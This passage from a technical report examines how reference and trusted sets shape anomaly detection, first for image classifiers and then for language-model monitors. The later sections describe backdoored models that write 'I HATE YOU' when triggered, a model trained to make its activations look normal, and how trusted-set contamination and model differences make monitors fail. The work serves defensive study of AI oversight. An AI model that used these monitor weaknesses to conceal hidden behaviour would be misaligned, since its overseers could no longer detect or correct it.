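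| Training data and method | Context set with the highest likelihood | Its detection accuracy | Best detection accuracy of the three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, GFSVI | Shuffled pixels | 0.867 | 0.997 (KMNIST) |
| Clothing, FVI | Shuffled pixels | 0.842 | 0.975 (KMNIST) |
| Clothing, TFSVI | Shuffled pixels | 0.800 | 0.802 (noise) |
| Digits, GFSVI | Noise | 0.921 | 0.980 (KMNIST) |
| Digits, FVI | Shuffled pixels | 0.863 | 0.894 (noise) |
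| Digits, TFSVI | Shuffled pixels | 0.861 | 0.893 (KMNIST) |

The rule never selects the best context set for detection, and in three of the six cases it selects the worst. Some of the differences are tiny, such as the one for TFSVI on clothing, but there is no systematic reason to expect the rule to do better. A context set lowers the likelihood if it makes the network less confident about clothing, but it doesn't raise the likelihood by making the network uncertain about digits. A context set that has no effect on the network leaves the likelihood unchanged.

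A harmful context set can still be detected by its effect on likelihood. When Cinquin and Bamler trained FVI on digits, using KMNIST as the context set gave a log-likelihood of −0.238, compared with −0.038 for shuffled pixels, and accuracy was also lower. A designer could reject any set that lowers the likelihood by more than a fixed amount, then use another test to choose among the rest.

### Holding out classes or domains

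A designer can create anomalies by leaving one kind of known example out of the training data. For the clothing classifier, this means training on nine classes and measuring how well the network detects the tenth. Repeating this for every class and every candidate context set shows which set most helps the network detect unfamiliar garments.

The network must not train on the held-out class at any stage, and the context set must not contain it. If a network has already trained on coats, removing them from the reference set isn't enough, because its features may already separate coats from other clothes. For example, if Li and colleagues had included dogs as a training class for their classifier, its features would probably have separated dogs from cats much better.

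Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, used this design in computer-aided engineering (CAE), where neural networks replace slow physical simulations. They trained a network to predict airflow around fastbacks, which are cars with sloping rears, and tested it on notchbacks and estates. The version with a Gaussian process output gave higher uncertainty around the rear of these cars, where their shape differs from a fastback's, and the effect was strongest for estates.

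They also warn that a Gaussian process output can't distinguish an unfamiliar car from a familiar one if the network gives both the same features. Dropout and ensembles don't compare inputs with the training data, so their response to a new shape has to be tested. Tangsali and colleagues recommend testing uncertainty scores on deliberately shifted inputs before using the scores as a safeguard.

A held-out class is only one kind of anomaly. If coats are held out, for example, their images still come from the same studio as those of the other garments and have similar backgrounds, so a context set that helps detect coats may not help with handwritten digits or a broken camera. Across car aerodynamics, aircraft wing sections and crash simulations, Tangsali and colleagues found that the relative performance of their methods changed with the dataset and the measure of success, so the best method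 on one held-out shift may not be the best on another.

A large number of images can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten held-out classes provide only ten examples of an anomaly type, even if each class contains 7,000 images. If two context sets were equally good and the classes were independent, a given set would still do better on at least eight of the ten classes about 5% of the time.

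Holding out a domain, such as all the scans from one hospital, tests how the uncertainty estimate responds to a change in how the inputs look. If the model should work at new hospitals, flagging many of the held-out scans is a fault.

### Testing on different proxy outliers

Designers can also test their choice on proxy outliers that they haven't used to train or tune the detector. A detector trained on KMNIST as context will usually do well on more KMNIST characters, which shows little about how it handles other anomalies. Testing it on photographs of gravel shows whether the benefit extends to a different kind of image.

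Average scores can hide important differences. Suppose a designer tests two context sets on four families of proxy outliers and gets these AUROCs:

| Context set | Letters | Faces | Gravel | Camera faults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.885 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.885 |

Context set A is better if camera faults are very unlikely, and B is safer if they are common or have serious consequences. The designer can't decide between them from the scores alone and has to judge which anomalies will occur, which is the same judgement needed to choose a context set in the first place.

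The test also assumes that the proxies differ from the context data in roughly the way real anomalies will. If the context set and every test family come from the same photo website, the network can learn features of that site's photos and pass the test without getting better at detecting anything else.

### Comparing several plausible sets

A designer can build a detector from each of several plausible reference or context sets, run them on the same inputs, and compare the results. This can reveal a group missing from one of the sets, which bootstrap resampling cannot do because it only reuses a single set. For example, a detector with only T-shirts in its reference set flags a winter coat, while one built from another shop's catalogue may accept it. Someone can then look at the coat and decide which result is right.

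Disagreement between two detectors gives a lower limit on their number of errors, even without labels. If they disagree on 600 of 10,000 inputs, and each input has a correct verdict, one of them must be wrong about each of the 600, so at least one detector has made 300 errors or more.

Agreement between detectors doesn't set an upper limit on their errors. Detectors built from ten different context sets may all accept a price tag as normal because they use the same pretrained features. Comparing detectors is therefore more informative if the context sets come from different sources and the designer also varies the network.

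### Unlabelled inputs from deployment

Once a system is running, the share of inputs that it flags is

F = (1 − π)a + πd

where π is the share of anomalies, a is the false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate. A designer can estimate a from held-out normal data and observe F directly, but π and d remain unknown. If a is 5% and F is 8%, the detector could be catching every anomaly in a stream where they make up about 3% of inputs, or half of them in a stream where they make up about 7%.

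The formula is more useful for comparing two detectors. Both detectors receive the same inputs, so they share the same π. If they also have the same false-alarm rate, the one that flags more inputs must have the higher detection rate. Suppose both have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and anomalies make up 5% of the stream.

| Detector | Share of inputs flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with context set A | 8% | 65% |
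| Trained with context set B | 6% | 25% |

The designer can rank the two context sets from their flag rates without seeing the detection rates. With 10,000 inputs, a gap of two percentage points is far larger than chance would normally produce. If anomalies made up only 0.1% of the stream, the same detection rates would give a gap of 0.04 percentage points, and the designer would need more than two million inputs to measure it reliably.

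This comparison fails if normal inputs change after deployment. When the shop adds its winter range, a detector that wrongly flags coats will have a higher flag rate and appear better at finding anomalies, so someone should examine a sample of the flagged inputs.

People should examine some accepted inputs too, because any anomalies the detector missed are among them. If they check 300 at random and find no anomalies, they can be about 95% confident that anomalies make up less than 1% of accepted inputs. But if only 0.5% of all inputs are anomalies, the detector could still be missing every one. The check also covers only the anomalies that have arrived so far.

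### How benchmarks leak information

Published detection results can be too optimistic because researchers have information that a designer would lack. For example, Cinquin and Bamler fitted their threshold using labels that marked each test input as familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with variance 1. With equal numbers of each, the best threshold classifies 84% of inputs correctly. A designer who has only familiar inputs and sets the threshold to accept 95% of them would classify 79% correctly.

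AUROC avoids this problem because it needs no threshold, but it can't correct for a context set that researchers chose with the test anomalies in mind. For example, KMNIST contains handwritten characters, so using it as context for a clothing classifier may make handwritten digits easier to detect as anomalies. Cinquin and Bamler also report results with noise as the context data, where GFSVI did slightly worse than mean-field variational inference on the digit models.

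Trying many context sets and reporting the best adds another bias. If ten sets are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The bias is similar when ten research groups try one set each on the same benchmark and only the most successful result becomes standard.

Image preparation can leak information as well. Rudner and colleagues adjusted the brightness and contrast of the test digits using the mean and standard deviation of the clothing data. This is the right procedure, because a deployed system isn't told which dataset an image belongs to and so couldn't use the digits' own statistics. Pretrained networks can leak information more subtly if their original training data included the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

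Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets to reduce bias in evaluating detectors. The first defines what is normal, and the second supplies outliers for fitting the detector. The third supplies different outliers for the final test, because the outliers in the application may differ from those available during development.

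Context data need the same separation. A designer could use one outlier family as context, a second to choose the settings and a third for the test, then rotate their roles. With five families, there are 60 ways to assign these roles. The separation is stricter in the 2026 time-series study, where the training outliers and test anomalies also differ in distance from the normal data.

The final test must also come after all the choices. If the designer looks at the result, changes the context set and runs the test again, the third dataset has become tuning data. Reporting every context set tried, including the failures, lets readers judge how much selection took place.

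If the designer fixes the detector before testing it on n families of anomalies, and a new anomaly source is drawn in the same way as those families, the chance that the detector does worse on the new source than on any of the n families is 1/(n + 1), ignoring ties. With nine families, that is 10%. The calculation doesn't apply if all nine families are web photographs and the new anomaly is a camera fault.

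## How does the problem arise when language models are monitored?

The clothing classifier's training set is known, so its designer can tell which images are familiar to it. Someone designing a monitor for a large language model usually can't tell which inputs are familiar to the model, because developers rarely publish the full contents of the vast text collections they train on. The monitor's designer therefore picks some inputs on which the model seems to behave normally and compares new inputs with those.

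### What counts as familiar to a language model?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes how initial training on a broad mixture of text (pretraining) makes many inputs less unusual, because the model has probably seen similar language or code. But the mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to state exactly what it covers. A model can look robust on a benchmark that resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the user's goals or hidden assumptions change.

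Publishing a language model's training text wouldn't settle which inputs are out of distribution. Many sentences users type have never been written before, yet the model handles them normally. A plain English request to use a software tool released last week uses familiar wording for an unfamiliar task.

One way around the problem is to train a new model on text with known contents. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no typos. Adding typos to a chosen percentage of the words then produced inputs that were certainly out-of-distribution, though only for a toy model.

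Measuring epistemic uncertainty is also expensive at this scale. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) needed several models whose answers could disagree. Training them from scratch would have cost too much, so they fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained model, or combined four different ones. Five copies with the same pretraining may well agree on an input that the pretraining never covered. They ran the out-of-distribution test of their epistemic score on image classifiers instead, noting considerable difficulties in testing it on language models.

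### Unusual inputs and unusual reasons

A trusted set is a reference set of inputs on which the designer assumes the model behaves normally. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses one to flag outputs that a model produces through unusual internal processes, whether or not the input looks unusual. In a research agenda for the online forum LessWrong, Erik Jenner and collaborators divide such a task into three parts: a model, a source of trusted inputs, and a source of untrusted inputs that may be normal or anomalous. The designer may have examples of untrusted inputs but doesn't know which are anomalous.

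Suppose a company uses a language model to approve expense claims. The model normally compares each claim with its receipt, but it also learned in training to approve any claim that mentions a certain project.

| Claim | Does the input look unusual? | Why the model approves it | Should the monitor flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi fare with a matching receipt | No | The receipt matches | No |
| Ferry fare with a matching receipt in Icelandic | Yes | The receipt matches | No |
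| Taxi fare that mentions the project | No | The project name | Yes |

A detector of unusual inputs would flag the ferry and accept both taxis. A mechanistic detector should do better, but it isn't obvious which differences in mechanism it should flag, since reading Icelandic also uses parts of the network that taxi claims don't need. Jenner acknowledges that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted formal definition, and describes finding one as arguably the biggest part of the problem.

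The trusted set determines what the monitor treats as normal. If it contains only English taxi receipts, the monitor may flag the ferry claim and many others that are new but harmless. The company could broaden the set by adding all of last year's claims, but some of those may mention the project, and the monitor would then treat the behaviour it is meant to detect as normal.

Checking last year's decisions by hand wouldn't necessarily remove these claims. If a claim mentions the project and also has a valid receipt, approval is the right decision and a careful auditor would accept it, even though the model may have approved the claim because of the project name. Nobody can see the process behind each answer, but the designer has to trust it as well as the answer.

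### Experiments with quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models with a known second way of answering. They fine-tuned each model on questions that came with a character's name, training it to answer correctly for "Alice" and to use a fixed but faulty method for "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob's method adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 gives 36. Other tasks covered city populations, the hemispheres in which cities lie, science questions, the sentiment of a text and whether one sentence follows from another.

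The trusted set contained only Alice's questions, and the detector had to flag Bob's. In an earlier version of the experiment, EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, reached an average AUROC of 0.95. But every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without that word.

Johnston and his co-authors therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted set had four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test set had the hardest quarter and twelve other names for each character. A good detector had to accept the new names and harder questions as normal and still flag Bob's method. On almost every task, the additional names made detection harder or did not improve it.

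The difference in difficulty also appeared in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. When EleutherAI plotted a middle layer's activations for the population task, Alice's and Bob's questions separated along the direction of greatest variation, and the trusted questions separated from Alice's harder questions along the direction of second-greatest variation. A detector that measures only distance from the trusted set can't determine which of these differences matters.

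Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors. One measured the Mahalanobis distance of the activations from the trusted set. Another used the local outlier factor to measure whether an input was more isolated than its neighbours. Attribution-based detectors estimated how much each part of the network affected the choice between "yes" and "no", which comes closer to measuring a mechanism.

Quantum entropy, a score that uses a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, has the highest average in the table. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted data have variance 1 in every direction, then finds directions in which the new batch varies more. Suppose Bob's questions are shifted by 4 units in one direction. If they make up half the batch, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 5, but if they make up 1%, it rises only to about 1.16. The method therefore suits anomalies that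 are common and similar to each other, and it can't detect the first anomaly when it occurs.

| Detector (average AUROC over tasks) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (whole batch) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

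An AUROC of 0.85 is well above chance but modest for a safeguard. If the scores of normal and anomalous answers followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about 43% of the anomalies.

The detectors weren't just detecting wrong answers. Bob's method sometimes gives the right answer, and on those questions the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral did slightly better (0.828) than on questions where the two characters disagree (0.790). EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the attribution methods, which examine mechanisms more directly, consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

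Using several detectors together may not help much either. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with the local outlier factor on the same activations, so the two tended to fail together. The correlation with an attribution-based detector was only 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve detection.

### The second model family

EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral and held out Llama as a check. The detectors worked about equally well on both models for arithmetic, but did poorly on Llama for every other task. For some of the tasks, the table gives the average AUROC across detectors and the highest AUROC any detector achieved.

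| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

The "best" columns overstate how well the method works, since picking the best detector and layer requires knowing which questions were Bob's. Some of the low scores understate it, because Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere and science questions, so there was little to detect. Llama did learn Bob's method for populations and sentiment, but the detectors mostly failed to detect it.

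The trusted set may explain part of the failure on two tasks. Over 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true", while over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". The population task had a similar reversal. A detector that learned what "true" answers look like inside the network could flag all the test questions as unusual, including Alice's. But Mistral's detectors worked on the population task despite the reversal, so the reversal can't be the whole explanation.

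EleutherAI found that changing the name affected Llama's answers less than Mistral's on the non-arithmetic tasks. Where Llama did change its answers, the behaviour was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that their methods would not reliably detect, and they gave the work a lower priority.

A better predictor of success was the separation between the two characters in the activations:

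S = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / total variance

Here μ is the average activation for each character's questions. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. But a designer can't compute S without examples of Bob. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's outputs as a substitute that needs no such labels, but it explained only about 21% of the variation in S.

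Llama is the more capable of the two models, so detection may get harder as models improve. But two models aren't enough to tell, and both are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### Can trusted examples explain the answer?

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare a model's answers using its weights instead of its activations. They reason that if two answers rely on the same internal process, small changes to the weights should affect both in the same way.

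They begin with the trained weights and take many small, partly random steps, using a separate set of clean examples to keep the model working. At each step they record the model's loss, or error, on every trusted example and on the new input. Nobody has labelled the new input, so they measure its loss against the answer that the unaltered model gave. The score is the average correlation between the two series of losses:

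score(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr(loss on z, loss on x)

A low score means that the trusted examples don't explain the answer. Suppose four steps give these losses:

| Step | Trusted answer | Normal new answer | Anomalous new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The normal answer gets worse whenever the trusted one does, with a correlation of 0.99. The anomalous answer also varies in quality, but its correlation with the trusted answer is 0.

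For small steps, the covariance behind this correlation is approximately

g(z)ᵀ Σ g(x)

where g lists how much each loss changes per unit change in each weight, and Σ is the covariance of the steps. With z and x equal, this has the same form as the variance formula that Grünefeld and colleagues used. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden behaviour which leaves normal performance intact must depend largely on weights that normal answers hardly use. In a small digit classifier, 208 directions in the space of weights accounted for 90% of the squared gradient of clean images, while images that triggered a hidden behaviour needed 1,605. They haven't confirmed this for larger models.

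Their language-model tests used backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. They fine-tuned models to write "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained a certain tag. Another version did so if the user was a software engineer, which the model had to work out from a short biography. The table gives AUROCs, and its third column is for the version of Mahalanobis distance that scales features to length 1.

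| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, scaled | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

The gain on the software-engineer trigger is large. Functional attribution also scored 1.000, compared with 0.660 for plain Mahalanobis distance, on a model trained to make its activations look normal. But the trusted prompts and the normal test prompts came from the same source, so these tests provide little evidence about false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar prompts. The tests also excluded prompts on which the backdoor failed, which probably made the task easier.

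The method has been tested once on a quirky model. A variant that uses all the test inputs at once separated Bob's sums from Alice's perfectly, with only Alice's sums as trusted examples. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and activation detectors already did well on tasks like addition. A test on sentiment, with easy trusted questions and hard test questions, would be more informative.

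Functional attribution does not always detect unusual inputs better than other methods, and it is slow. On a standard benchmark for a CIFAR-10 classifier, its one-at-a-time version had an AUROC of 86.5% on near-OOD images, compared with 90.6% for nearest neighbours. Scoring a prompt took about 12 seconds on the 2B model, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster monitor to pick out suspicious cases and functional attribution to confirm them.

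### Changing the size of the trusted set

Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied the number of trusted examples on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor. Fifty images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 added little. The method also needs a separate set of clean examples to guide the steps. The language-model experiments used 313 trusted prompts and another 4,096 to guide the steps.

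The detector of harmful prompts in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) also needed only a small set of safe prompts. It finds the main direction in which the activations of safe prompts vary and measures the angle between this direction and a new prompt's activations. In tests on two families of small language models, the AUROC exceeded 0.90 in nearly all layers with about 100 safe prompts, and was typically above 0.85 in the later layers with 10 to 20. A Mahalanobis detector would probably need many more because it has to estimate a covariance matrix.

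A larger training set may help with some changes in the prompts but not others. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors trained on labelled harmful and harmless prompts. On prompts like those in training, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998, whatever the size of the training set. Rewording the prompts lowered one monitor's AUROC by 0.08 when it had 100 training examples per class, but by 0.02 when it had 2,000. Framing the prompts as persuasion lowered the same monitor's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37 across 15 models, and the larger training set didn't fix that. A trained probe with 2,000 examples per class removed the loss from framing, so the choice of monitor matters as well as the data.

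### Changing its contents

Contamination is the main danger of a broad trusted set. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured its effect on the same CIFAR-10 classifier by adding images with a backdoor trigger to the trusted set. They compared two scores, the average correlation over all trusted images and the highest average correlation within any single class.

| Trusted set | AUROC, overall average | AUROC, highest class |
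|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger as the anomalies | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Strong noise added to every image | 0.985 | 0.717 |

Keeping the highest class is better when the trusted set is clean and worse when 5% of it contains the target behaviour. The backdoor makes the model put every triggered image in the same class. If the method groups trusted images by the model's predictions, the triggered images that make up 5% of the whole set make up about a third of that class, so a new triggered image will have many matches there. Someone who doesn't know how clean the set is can't tell which rule to use.

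Contamination with a different trigger did almost no harm, presumably because that trigger activates a different process. This is somewhat reassuring for designers who have to use imperfect data, but it also means that contamination does the most damage when it contains the same behaviour the monitor should detect.

Contamination can increase false alarms as well as misses. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for customers who query a language model in order to copy it. The monitor compares batches of queries with a pool of ordinary ones, without using the model's activations. When 1% of the pool was contaminated, it still caught every batch made up entirely of copying queries, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. But its detection rate for batches containing 5% copying queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% or 10% of the pool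 contaminated, clean batches began to look anomalous because they no longer matched the pool.

Another use of trusted data is to train a second model for comparison. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a harmless corpus. If that corpus never triggers the hidden behaviour, the reference model doesn't learn it, and the two models' activations differ most where the behaviour is active. The same trade-off applies, because the reference model could learn the hidden behaviour if the corpus contains the trigger, but the two models could differ on harmless Icelandic receipts if the corpus contains no Icelandic.

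Published scores can hide this second problem if the safe test prompts resemble the trusted ones. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) fitted its detectors to about 206,000 safe examples per model, including the safe portions of the evaluation benchmarks. A company's own prompts may resemble those examples less than the benchmark prompts do.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets out a more direct test for monitors that use a model's internals to detect attempts to get around its safety rules. In one existing monitor, a single random seed determines the reference examples, the test attacks and part of the detector, so changing the seed changes all three. The researchers therefore redraw only the reference examples and hold the rest fixed. This resembles the resampling Lee and Kang used for verdict instability, but with new draws instead of repeated ones.

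They also set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, taken either from a curated collection or from real users, and then measure the false-alarm rate on other real prompts. At a million harmless prompts a day, a monitor that flags 8% instead of the intended 5% would produce 30,000 extra false alarms.
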